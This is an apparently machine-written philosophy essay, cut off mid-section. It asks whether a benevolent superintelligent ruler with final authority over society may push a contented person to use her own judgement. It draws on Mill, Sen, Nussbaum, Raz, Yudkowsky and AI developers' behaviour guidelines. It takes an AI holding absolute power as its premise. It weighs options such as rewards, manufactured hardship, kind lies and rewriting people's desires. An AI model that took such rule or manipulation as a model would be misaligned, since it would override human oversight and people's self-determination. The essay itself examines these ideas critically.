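# Whether a superintelligent ruler may make people use their abilities against their wishes

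## Mill's good despot and the question he leaves open

Political philosophers have long argued over whether a wise and well-meaning ruler with absolute power would govern people better than they can govern themselves. A newer version of the problem replaces this ruler with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Suppose the AI has final authority over a society and can enforce its decisions. It is benevolent, can meet every need, and is convinced that people live better when they use abilities such as judgement, planning, practical skill and self-government, which grow with practice. Many of its subjects would rather not use them. May it make them do so anyway, and if so, by what means?

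Mara, an invented subject of such a ruler, is a healthy adult of sound mind, and she is content. She has asked the ruler to run all her affairs, so it picks her flat and her meals, settles her quarrels with the neighbours and decides how she spends her evenings. The ruler has offered her a seat on a neighbourhood council, a workshop with a patient teacher, and the chance to plan her own week. She declines every time. She has heard why the ruler thinks she is missing something, and is unmoved. Nobody else loses anything by her idleness, because the ruler can do whatever she leaves undone. She may take her affairs back whenever she likes, but so far she has not wanted to.

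Milder versions of her wish are fairly common. In *The Perfect Politician*, Theodore Lechterman reports a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. The figure was above 75% for Chinese respondents, 40% for Americans and 31% for Britons. Replacing a legislator is a much smaller step than handing over one's evenings, but both ideas have a similar appeal to people who believe somebody else would do better.

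### What the good despot does to the people

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacked the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He sets aside the objections that good despots are rare and that no one person could do the job, and grants that the despot would provide good laws, honest officials, fair courts and light taxes. He points out that this concedes a lot, because the monarch would have to be "all-seeing", correctly informed about every branch of administration in every district, with only twenty-four hours a day to do the work. No human could manage that, but a superintelligence could, so what Mill granted for the sake of argument is true in the case considered here.

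The concession is a problem for many defenders of democracy. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that takes people's preferences into account but governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Lechterman argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to admit that handing power to a reliable algocrat is a moral obligation. Mill also judges governments by their results, but he avoids this conclusion because he counts the virtue and intelligence of the citizens among those results. He writes in his second chapter that promoting these qualities is the most important merit a government can have.

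Mill's case against the despot starts with the point that absolute power, by definition, makes everyone else passive. One will decides everything and disobeying it is a crime, so nobody else has a voice in their common future. He believes that all but a few people in a generation do the work of thinking only when they expect to put the results to some use. Under the despot, an ordinary subject can at most offer suggestions, with little hope that anyone in power will hear of them, and so stops thinking about public affairs. A few scholars will still think for pleasure, and the bureaucracy will train its recruits. Everyone else keeps some practical intelligence, because each household must still manage its daily business, but they understand larger matters only as well as someone who has "never handled a tool" understands a craft.

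Mill argues that people's moral capacities under a good despot shrink along with their sphere of action. "The food of feeling is action," he writes, and even family affection depends on the things people do for one another. He thinks people who have nothing to do for their country will not care about it. Their religion dwindles to concern for their own salvation, and they turn to material comfort and, once that is secure, amusement. Public duties have the opposite effect. Later in the same chapter, Mill credits the courts and assembly of Athens with raising the average citizen's intellect beyond that of any other mass of people, ancient or modern. He finds a similar but weaker effect in English jury service and parish office, which require people to weigh interests other than their own.

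Some of Mill's argument depends on the despot being human. He warns that a weakened nation ends up overrun by a stronger one, and that a mild despot makes people readier to submit to a cruel successor, as Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius. A superintelligence that stays benevolent, outlives its subjects and cannot lose a war removes both dangers. But the psychological harm gets worse. Mill's subjects still had households to run, which kept some of their wits in use, and Mara doesn't even have a household to run. His claim about motive is open to doubt, since plenty of people play chess or learn dead languages for no further purpose, and he supports it with little beyond historical examples. But the claim only needs to be true of some people, and Mara is one of them.

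Setting aside the conquerors and Tiberius, Mill's argument is that a life of undeveloped faculties is a poorer life, however safe and pleasant. He had said so two years earlier, in *On Liberty* (1859). He allows there that someone might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm without ever using judgement, but asks what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. Even if automatons in human form could build houses and try lawsuits, he argues, it would be a considerable loss to exchange living men and women for them. Mill also accepts that some people truly want nothing more than they have and bear no grudge against those who have more, but he admires them only if they are trying to become better people or to do good to others. Otherwise, he attributes their contentment to "mere unmanliness and want of spirit". This is a harsh judgement of Mara, but it does not yet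 entitle anyone to do anything about her.

### Two ways out of despotism

Mill considers two ways in which a good despot might avoid the damage, and he thinks that both lead out of despotism altogether.

The despot may hold power in reserve and let the people govern themselves in practice. Such a monarch would permit a free press, leave local business to local people and consult elected councils, while keeping control of taxation and the final say over the laws. Mill grants that this would undo much of the harm. But people who can form opinions will sometimes oppose the monarch. If the monarch then gives way to the majority, he has become a constitutional king. If not, he must put down the opposition or live in permanent conflict with it, and Mill thinks that conflict can end only when the monarch yields or is replaced by someone who will. Until then the people are free only because the monarch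 allows it. They are "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master", a condition that philosophers now call domination.

The people would not win against a superintelligence. Mill's forecast depends on a balance of force that no longer exists, so a half-abdicated ruler could last indefinitely, and its subjects would still live by its permission. In any case, holding power in reserve does nothing for Mara, because it creates openings for people who want them, and she has already turned down the council seat.

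Education is the other way out. Mill says that educating the people in earnest would be a despot's best excuse, but that it would also end the despotism, because any education that makes people more than machines eventually leads them to claim control of their own actions. His example is the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century, who were taught by the Jesuits. Even that schooling was real enough to make them want freedom. He concludes that whatever strengthens a faculty, however slightly, increases the desire to use it unhindered. If he is right, a ruler that gets Mara to plan her own week should expect her to want a say in larger things one day, including whether it ought to rule. But one example is weak support for a general law, and a ruler able to shape desires directly might produce competent planners who don't want a say in government. Mill's prediction seems reasonable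 for a monarch who has only schoolmasters to work with.

### A ruler that sets out to cure passivity

Neither way out describes a ruler that agrees with Mill about passivity, keeps all its power, and uses that power to make people think and act for themselves. Mill mentions a good despot who "insists on doing them good", and his example is Colbert, the minister of Louis XIV who tied French manufacturers to fixed processes. But Colbert wanted the work done better. He was not trying to make the manufacturers use their own judgement, and his rules made them use it less.

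Mill comes closer when he discusses societies he considered undeveloped. For a people just out of slavery, he recommends a "government of leading-strings", named after the straps with which adults held up a toddler. This government has force but seldom uses it, and Mill accepts it only as a way of training people to walk alone. Yvonne Chiu and Robert Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), piece together the whole programme from Mill's writings. The despot first teaches obedience and steady work. Secure peasant holdings then reward foresight and self-control. Later, the people resist local tyrants and take part in advisory councils, until they can do without the despot. Chiu and Taylor find Mill weakest on motive, since he never satisfactorily explains why a ruler would work patiently towards losing power. The programme also rests on a ranking of peoples as civilised or barbarous,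 and Mill used it to defend British rule in India.

A benevolent superintelligence has the motive by definition, but it cannot simply adopt the programme. Mill allowed such despotism only over people whom free discussion could not yet improve, and Mara can follow an argument. His despot was also supposed to make itself unnecessary, whereas the superintelligent ruler may have no such plan. Under the leading-strings, people still have to do much for themselves because no human government can regulate every detail of life. A superintelligence can, so its subjects will know that any room it leaves them is deliberate.

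Mill's own standard nevertheless gives some support to such a ruler. He says that a government that fits its people for their next step forward "may be forgiven almost any amount of other demerit compatible with progress". But *On Liberty* allows society to use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others; their own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Mill could hold both views because he thought that people exercise judgement only in making choices, and that restraining them in what concerns only themselves develops nothing of value, except perhaps the strength to resist. On this view, a government that wants to develop people's faculties must leave them free.

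A superintelligence could create a case where the two views lead to different conclusions. Without giving Mara orders, it could arrange her circumstances so that she faces real choices with real results, and her judgement might well improve. Mill could then no longer object on psychological grounds, and he has few others, since he expressly gave up any appeal to abstract right and rested his principle on people's permanent interests as "progressive" beings. He therefore leaves open whether a ruler may do this to her against her wishes.

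Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery gives the ruler some reason to refuse Mara's request. He held that no one should be able to make such a sale, because it gives up all future freedom in a single act and so defeats the purpose of letting people choose. But Mara can change her mind tomorrow, and her staying is some evidence that the arrangement suits her. The argument is therefore a stronger reason never to hold her to the bargain than to turn her away. It still has some force against accepting her request, because after twenty years without making a decision, she may be in no condition to judge whether to leave.

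### Perfectionism, neutrality and paternalism

Perfectionists hold that some activities and ways of living are good whether or not people want them, and that governments may promote them. Steven Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), counts Mill among the perfectionist liberals, who are wary of force because they consider running one's own life one of the chief goods. Joseph Raz, who argued that governments may promote valuable and self-directed lives, is the leading recent figure.

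Defenders of neutrality, most prominently John Rawls, hold that the state may not act on contested conceptions of the good (views about what makes a life worth living) or use them to justify its acts. They need not think that all lives are equally good. A neutral ruler who privately agreed with all of Mill's diagnosis would still not be entitled to act on it if Mara's disagreement were reasonable.

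The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only for their own good. One can do this with or without a theory of the good. A ruler that chooses Mara's dinner is not being paternalistic, because she asked it to, but it risks becoming so when it pushes her to choose for herself. The milder kinds of paternalism would not justify that push. One kind permits interference only to make sure that people know what they are doing, and Mara does. Another corrects people whose means defeat their own ends, but her means serve her ends very well, so the ruler has to maintain that the ends themselves are mistaken.

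### What the ruler could do

The ruler's methods range from mild to drastic, but the order is rough and depends on how strongly each is applied. A small penalty may put less pressure on Mara than an enormous reward.

1. Opportunity. The ruler keeps the workshop and the council seat open, and may arrange matters so that taking part is the easy default, which the theorists Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call a nudge. The openings have to be real. The certainty that effort is useless, Mill observes, holds people back more than any ban, and a council whose every mistake the ruler quietly repairs would teach its members just that.

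2. Persuasion. Mill lets anyone reason or plead with a person who is wasting a life. He was thinking of human persuaders, whom a stubborn listener can resist.

3. Reward. Mara gets a larger flat if she joins the council. Mill discusses the reverse case, a tax meant purely to put people off drink, and says that it differs from prohibition "only in degree".

4. Withheld help. The ruler stops planning her week. Mill comes nearest to approving here: in *On Liberty* he wants people to do many things for themselves even where officials would do them better, as part of their "mental education". He treats this as a matter of development and not of liberty. His examples are juries, local government and voluntary associations, and none of them involves refusing someone who has asked for help.

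5. Created hardship. The ruler lets the water supply fail, so that Mara and her neighbours must work out how to mend it.

6. Compulsion. The ruler orders her to serve on the council and punishes her if she stays at home. Mill would compel children's education without hesitation, and he would make adults give evidence in court or share in the common defence because others depend on it. Nobody depends on Mara, so that justification lapses.

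7. Altering what people want. The ruler changes Mara's desires, by conditioning or by working directly on her brain, until she longs to plan and build. She would feel no pressure, and afterwards she would probably be grateful. Yet in *On Liberty* Mill says that someone whose desires are not their own has no more character than a steam-engine, and it is hard to see how desires installed by the ruler would be Mara's own.

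## Which abilities are promoted, and which preferences are overruled

The ruler's aim determines how far down that list of methods it has to go. It might want Mara to have certain abilities (such as planning a week or settling a quarrel fairly), to have real chances to use them, or to use them. A ruler with either of the first two aims could leave her on the sofa if it had taught her and kept the council seat open, but the third aim requires her to get up.

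### Capability and functioning

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen supplied the usual vocabulary for these differences. He calls the things a person actually does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in local politics, functionings. A person's capability is the range of functionings within reach. His standard illustration is the difference between fasting and starving: two people may eat equally little, but only one of them could have eaten. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he defines the capability set, in slightly simplified notation, as

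Q = { f(c(x)) : f ∈ F, x ∈ X }

Here x is a bundle of goods from the set X that the person can obtain. The function c gives the useful properties of those goods, such as the transport a bicycle provides, and f is one of the ways, from the set F, that the person can use them. Each pairing of goods and uses yields a possible way of living, and Q is the set of these. Mara's freedom can therefore shrink if either X or F shrinks. The ruler has made X enormous, but F contains only what she is able to do with what she has. If she forgets how to plan or handle a chisel, F gets smaller even though she can still use the workshop.

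Martha Nussbaum, who turned the approach into a theory of what governments owe their citizens, distinguishes a trained ability from the outside conditions for using it. Someone may argue well but live under a regime that silences critics, or live in a free country but never have learned to argue. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that every citizen should have, each requiring both the ability and the conditions. One is practical reason, which includes being able to reflect critically on the planning of one's own life. She thinks government should secure these capabilities for adults but let them decide whether to use them.

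Part of her reason is respect for people who turn down an opportunity on principle. The Amish, for example, mostly stay out of politics for religious reasons. They can support a right to vote, but a legal duty to vote would conflict with their way of life. She also thinks many functionings are worth having partly because they are chosen, so forced play, for instance, is hardly play. Her policy gives Mara the workshop, the teacher and the council seat without requiring her to use them. Mara could even say that she already used her practical reason when she decided to hand everything over.

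But an ability that nobody uses may fade, and then a ruler that promotes the ability without requiring its use will fail to preserve it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues looked for this kind of decay in airline pilots, who leave most of the flying to autopilots. They tested sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much of the automation the pilots could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with mental tasks: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step of navigation, and noticing that an instrument had failed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the abilities the ruler cares about could fade without use, because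 they are more like navigating than steering.

Nussbaum partly accepts the point. She allows that a government has a stronger case for promoting a function itself when many other capabilities depend on it, though only within limits set by a concern for liberty. The ruler could argue that judgement is the clearest example, because Mara needs it to decide whether to go on as she is.

The argument from decay supports at most as much use as it takes to keep an ability. Pilots keep up their skills with periodic simulator sessions and don't have to fly every trip by hand. Mara could let her woodworking lapse altogether, since the ruler could teach it to her again if she asked. But if she lost her judgement, she might never ask for it back. So the argument could support having her review her arrangement once a year, consider the alternatives and decide again. It doesn't support making her run her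 own affairs for the rest of the year. To justify that, the ruler would have to believe that using her abilities is good for her even when she is in no danger of losing them.

### What Mara wants

"She would rather not" can describe several states of mind, and pushing her overrules only some of them. If Mara turns down the council whenever it rains and regrets it by morning, a passing want is getting in the way of a steadier one, and a reminder serves her better than doing as she says. If she avoids the workshop because she wrongly thinks the other beginners will laugh at her, correcting her mistake overrules nothing she cares about.

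The Mara of the original case has made no mistake that an explanation could correct. However, she may never have tried woodwork, and in *Utilitarianism* (1861) Mill lets only people who know both of two pleasures say which is better. By that rule she is poorly placed to compare the workshop with her present life, and so are most busy people, who haven't lived as she does. A two-week trial would help. If she agreed to one and found it boring, her refusal would be about as well informed as human preferences get.

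People also have desires about their desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt compares drug addicts who have the same craving but different attitudes to it. One hates the craving and wants to resist it, while another is glad to have it. If Mara is content to be idle, she resembles the willing addict. If she despises her idleness, she resembles the unwilling one, and a ruler that nags her is supporting a desire she already has. Even then, she has not asked to be forced, just as someone who wishes they were a braver swimmer has not asked to be pushed in.

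A person could ask the ruler in advance to overrule her later wishes. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to bind him tighter if he begs for release. Philosophers call this precommitment. When the crew ignore his pleas, they overrule what he wants at that moment but follow his earlier order.

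Ordinary people make such arrangements too. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in which a Philippine bank offered some customers an account that locked up their savings until a date or sum they chose. Of those offered it, 28% accepted. A year later, average balances among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. If Mara had signed a similar agreement at thirty, telling the ruler to stop planning her weeks if she ever let it plan them for a whole year, it could hold her to that over her protests. But most customers offered the account declined it, so the ruler can't presume that someone who never gave such an order would have given one.

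An order of this kind also loses authority over time. Ulysses foresaw a short madness with a known cause. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land, means to give it to the peasants, and fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs the land away in a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks her to in middle age. When he does ask, he has changed his mind, whereas Ulysses was bewitched. If Mara at fifty calmly disowns what she signed at thirty, the ruler faces two considered wishes, and enforcing the earlier one favors her younger self over her older self. A short term and a right to cancel at a month's notice would avoid most of this trouble.

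A more serious objection to relying on contentment is that people adjust their wants to their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. His example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting them without noticing why, which Elster contrasts with deliberately deciding to live with less. Sen worries about exhausted labourers and browbeaten wives who have learned to expect little and so report that they are satisfied. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who spent most of her life carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than the men and did not see this as something to protest against. A government that counted only satisfaction would leave these people's circumstances unchanged.

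Mara doesn't fit this diagnosis well, because an adaptive preference forms when people stop wanting what they can't have, and she is able to plan. The natural test for such a preference is to widen the person's options and see whether the want changes, and the ruler has already widened hers. The diagnosis would fit if Mara had left things to the ruler for so long that planning frightened her, and she told herself it was dull. She would then be unable to plan for lack of practice. Gentle lessons would restore the ability, and if she still refused once planning had become easy, the diagnosis would be wrong.

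People's wishes may also be suspect because the ruler itself has shaped them. Few people could live for years with something that anticipates their every need and still want the same things as before. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems change what their users prefer, argues that dealing with an AI helps to form people's wants as well as revealing them. Anyone who judges a system only by how well it satisfies expressed wants therefore cannot tell whether it respects people or has taught them to want what it provides.

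If Mara likes being served only because the ruler has served her, her contentment is weak evidence that being served suits her. But this does little to justify forcing her to plan for herself, because the ruler would also have produced any gratitude she might feel after ten years of that. For better evidence, it could look at what she wanted before it took over, or at people it has influenced less. It could also accept that, because it made her dependent, it owes her an easier way back to independence than a bystander would. None of this gives it reason to think that Mara is really an active person underneath.

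Small children have no settled view of how to live, so there is much less to overrule. Nussbaum would have them use certain abilities, not just have the option, because children learn to do things like read by doing them. Joel Feinberg, in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), argues that adults hold some of a child's future rights in trust and should keep as many paths as possible open for the child's adulthood. He discusses *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until sixteen. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had weighed the parents' beliefs without asking what the children wanted.

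Feinberg's argument would let the ruler make children practise judgement, which requires letting them make some mistakes that the ruler could prevent. The ruler has more reason to do so than a human state has, because if it waited on a child from birth, it would itself cause the adult's passivity. The choices that schooling leaves open justify it better than the child's later gratitude, since the schooling shaped the adult who feels grateful. An educated adult can still choose Mara's life, while someone raised in that life would struggle to choose any other. The Amish parents might answer that wanting children to have so many choices is already a contested view of the good life. The argument applies only to children, so it gives the ruler no authority over Mara unless the ruler may treat any wish it dislikes as a sign of immaturity.

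### What she would want if she knew more

A ruler reluctant to overrule anybody might say that Mara really agrees with it, or would if she could think clearly enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, developed the most ambitious version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond and believes it is inside. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box B would give him what he wanted, even though he asked for box A.

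Yudkowsky then extended this to all of humanity. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and give more weight to a no than to a yes. He meant this as a way to set up the first such AI, not to direct how one person spends their time. Humanity's combined wishes might well include a rule against improving people who decline it. He also used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the actual person. One sentence would be enough to explain Fred's, but explanation has already failed with Mara.

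The parts of Yudkowsky's formula give different results when the ruler applies them to Mara alone. Knowing more might or might not change her answer. Becoming more the person she wishes she were changes nothing, because she has no wish to be anyone else. Extra thinking is the problem. A Mara who had reflected for the equivalent of a century would have spent that time using the faculty that the actual Mara leaves idle. She would probably have come to enjoy it, so it would be no surprise if she recommended the reflective life.

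Even then, she might not recommend what the ruler hopes. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), identifies a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. The wiser Mara could love planning and still advise the ruler to leave the actual Mara alone, just as someone who came to love opera late in life may not want it imposed on their younger self.

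In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin grants that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal they would pursue if they were better informed. But he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what people would choose if they were different with what they actually choose. The political danger he saw is that anyone who equates the two can force people to do almost anything and maintain that they willed it.

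One test of whether an appeal to idealised wants is really perfectionism is whether the procedure could ever favour letting Mara stay on the sofa. The ruler is consulting her wishes if it settles beforehand how much information and reflection is enough, and accepts "leave me alone" as a possible answer. If it instead keeps adding reflection until the imagined Mara wants to plan, and then stops, it has decided on other grounds that planning is good.

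Serene Khader openly argues from such grounds. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she describes her approach as perfectionist and identifies the adaptive preferences that call for a response partly by their conflict with basic flourishing. Mara can argue more easily with a ruler that does the same, because she can dispute its account of flourishing, whereas she has no way to dispute its claim about what she would think in a hundred years.

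In the last case, Mara's refusal is neither hasty nor misinformed. She is glad to be as she is, never asked in advance, as Ulysses did, for her later wishes to be overruled, and did not learn to want less because she lacked options. If the ruler pushes her to use her abilities, it acts against her preferences on any honest reading, and it has to argue that she is wrong about her own good.

### Where AI developers draw the line

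Companies that build AI assistants face a small version of this problem when a user asks for finished work that they could have learned to do themselves. Anthropic addresses it in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document it uses to train its AI model, Claude. The document describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the user has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in the user's interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it.

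Mara passes the test of reflection, as far as anyone can tell by asking her. The clause about interest is harder to interpret. If her interest is only what she would endorse on reflection, the clause adds nothing to that test. If it is more than that, Claude needs some view of what is good for people. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without imposing its own notion of the good. They refer it to humanity's accumulated wisdom, by which, they say, supporting a person's growth counts as care and moralising counts as disrespect. This looks like a mild perfectionism, strongly limited by their instruction to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives.

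In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a text organised around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company uses this term to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In Nussbaum's terms, this aim is mostly about capability.

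*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the key passage. OpenAI wants a model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, or that a harder choice would better serve their deeper commitments. But it must not treat its forecast of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". That rules out acting on Mara's extrapolated wishes, even if the forecast is right. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. This seems fair of the email example, since most people know that regret, and the example doesn't show how to treat a user who has thought the matter over and still wants to do nothing.

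In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They count character and virtue as part of flourishing, along with health and close relationships. They recognise that this support could turn into paternalism, and they distinguish two cases by who sets the goals. In "consented guidance", users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher-order goals, whereas in "technocratic imposition" others define or enforce those goals for them. They write that some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, and that others must be able to choose one that fosters their long-term development.

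On this test, the ruler may coach the Mara who despises her idleness, if she agrees to it, and must leave the contented Mara alone. But Laukkonen and colleagues have in mind a world with many centres of oversight, where communities can adapt systems to their own purposes, while Mara has one ruler with final authority. The ruler could offer her a choice of strict or indulgent services, but it would still decide which services to offer, and a person's agreement to the only provider is weaker evidence of what they want than their choice among several.

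Anthropic, OpenAI and Laukkonen and colleagues all give great weight to a person's considered wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences deserve so much weight. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they reject the idea that aligning an AI with one person means maximising the satisfaction of that person's preferences, or that aligning it with many people means maximising the satisfaction of their combined preferences. They would have the people affected negotiate standards for the AI's conduct. For a ruler, those would be standards for the office of ruling, and people like Mara have little reason to agree to standards that make improving them part of the ruler's job.

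In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) think that even coherent preferences that are legitimate where people hold them often lead societies into dysfunction. They propose a floor that developers should build into AI regardless of what people prefer. Its objective is competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They defend this floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. Users say they value honesty but reward agreement, so systems that learn from their approval learn to flatter them.

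This is an appeal to idealised wants, and it works well for honesty because people themselves say they aspire to it. Mara has never said she aspires to plan her week, and Kazeev and Phan do not claim otherwise. Their floor restricts what the AI does and leaves people wide room to choose among goals. Although they judge human preferences severely, they do not give a ruler permission to make her live differently.

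They would also bar the ruler from telling kind lies, one of its easier methods. They warn that a system that cares only about outcomes will discover that such lies work, because inflated confidence in a treatment keeps patients taking it and exaggerated encouragement gets people through marathon training. They call this the paternalism loophole and close it by forbidding these lies however good the result, while still letting the AI choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest clinician may. The ruler could then tell Mara that she might enjoy the council, but not that the neighbours are unable to manage without her.

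## Raz's argument that governments may promote valuable autonomous lives

The ruler needs an account of Mara's good that does not depend on her agreement if it is to tell her that she is mistaken about it. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher born in Haifa in 1939 who spent most of his career at Oxford, developed such an account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Textbooks call his position perfectionist liberalism, though John Finnis writes in a memoir for the British Academy that Raz eventually distanced himself from the label.

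### Why a good life needs autonomy

Raz begins with well-being. He thinks a person's life goes well when they succeed in worthwhile pursuits that they have willingly taken up, such as a trade, a marriage, a garden or a political cause. Getting what they want is not enough, because people adopt goals for the good they see in them, and reaching a goal does little for them if they were wrong about that good. Raz compares a successful gambler who does nothing but gamble with a farmer busy looking after livestock. Both may serve their own interests equally well, but he judges the farmer's life more successful.

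This gives the ruler an objection to Mara's life, though a weaker one than it might expect. Her evenings could be full of good things, since the ruler chooses them, but she isn't trying to do anything that she could fail at. However, Raz counts friendship as a worthwhile pursuit, and Mara may be a loyal friend and good company, which a diary kept by someone else would not show. To give the ruler a case, suppose that she has few close friends and mostly amuses herself.

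Even then, Raz's view of well-being limits what the ruler can do for Mara. On this view, well-being is success in a person's own pursuits, so other people can usually improve it only through those pursuits. Raz concludes that the way to help someone whose goals are bad for them is to get them to change those goals, because thwarting the goals puts nothing in their place. Ordering Mara to the council would fill her Tuesday evenings without giving her a new pursuit.

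Nothing in the argument so far requires a person to run her own life. A medieval nun might have succeeded at something worthwhile without having chosen it, and Raz accepts that people in many societies have lived well with little autonomy. But he thinks people in modern industrial societies cannot live well without it. They change jobs, towns and social circles, and have to keep learning skills their parents never needed. Their institutions are also based on choice. Where people choose whom to marry, for example, the choosing becomes part of what a marriage means to them. In such an environment, Raz writes, "there is no choice but to be autonomous", because people have no other way to prosper.

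This step in the argument does not fit Mara well. The ruler adapts for her however fast the world changes, so she will not lose her flat because she lacks a new skill. The point about institutions still applies to her for now. If the ruler picks her friends, she may have something less than what her neighbours mean by friendship. But that is true only while most of her neighbours still choose their own friends. If enough of them follow her example, the customs will change. Raz's argument therefore depends on a fact about society that a superintelligence could alter in either direction.

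### The pit and the island

Raz uses "autonomy" to mean being part author of one's own life. This requires the mental abilities to form plans and see how to carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, which is freedom from coercion and manipulation. A person who has all three can live autonomously, but does not do so if they drift through life without choosing anything that matters.

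Raz uses two stories to explain what makes a range of options adequate. The Man in the Pit has fallen down a hole and will spend the rest of his life there, unable to climb out or call for help. He has enough food within reach to stay alive, and once he gets used to the place he does not suffer. He can hardly move, but he can decide whether to eat or sleep now or a little later, and whether to scratch his ear.

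The Hounded Woman lives on a small desert island with a fierce, meat-eating animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength, cunning, stamina and willpower. She has no time to do, or even think about, anything except escaping from the beast.

Raz says that neither of them has an autonomous life. The man's choices are all trivial, while the woman's are all momentous, because one wrong step will get her eaten. People need both large and small choices, and many in between. They should be able to choose an occupation and decide when to comb their hair. The options must also differ from one another. Hundreds of identical houses offer less of a choice than one flat in town and one house in the suburbs. Raz adds that the need to protect the life people already have should not dominate their choices most of the time, as it does when every option but one would probably end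 that life.

The island example is a problem for any ruler that values faculty exercise, the use of human abilities, for its own sake. The woman on the island plans, judges and improvises at every waking moment, far more than a neighbourhood councillor. If using her abilities were enough to give her a good life, the ruler could improve Mara's by releasing a tiger in her street. Raz's account explains why this would be monstrous even if the tiger never caught anyone. Mara would be using her abilities constantly, but only for a purpose that the danger had forced on her.

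The same objection applies to milder kinds of engineered necessity, meaning a need or danger that a ruler creates or leaves in place so that people must use their abilities. If the water supply failed every day and everyone on the street spent their time hauling buckets and mending pipes, Mara's life would have much in common with life on Raz's island. If it failed for one afternoon each spring, her life would not, because Raz is concerned with what dominates most of a person's choices. His story therefore counts decisively against constant need, but it doesn't settle whether occasional small hardships are permissible.

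*Freedom, Desire, and Necessity* (Brixel 2023) gives a reason to worry even about the one afternoon. Drawing on Aristotle and Marx, Brixel argues that people do something autonomously only if they do it for its own sake, and not merely as a means to something else. A sailor who throws cargo overboard to save her ship knows what she is doing and prefers it to drowning, but the storm forces her to do it, much as a mugger would. On this view, if Mara mends a pump only because she is thirsty, she does not act autonomously, however ingenious she is. The condition would also exclude much ordinary paid work, which makes it a harsh standard for policy. It is compatible with Raz's theory, though, because Brixel describes single activities and Raz describes whole lives, and a largely autonomous life can include some unfree afternoons. But the ruler could not count Mara's hours at the pump as autonomous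 unless she came to do the work for its own sake.

Mara's days look more like those of the Man in the Pit, except that he has only trivial options and she has turned down the more significant ones. In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall describes a closer match, borrowed from Sen, in which someone never chooses but always gets what they would have chosen, because they would have chosen it. Wall thinks this person lacks control over their life, however well it suits them. He also points out that someone can autonomously choose a life in which they will make few further decisions, as Mara has. But like Raz, he thinks the autonomy that makes a life better is the kind people keep exercising throughout their lives.

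But Raz's own test of adequate options gives Mara some support. He says that people must be able to exercise all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, stimulating the senses and occupying the mind, "as well as to decline to develop any of them". He was probably thinking of someone who neglects music in order to run, not someone who neglects nearly everything. Still, he makes refusal part of having options, so a ruler that left Mara no way to refuse would take away part of what it wanted her to have. Wall objects that the test is too easy to pass. The Old Order Amish give their members plenty to do with their bodies, affections and minds, yet Wall does not think their community supports autonomy.

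### What governments may promote

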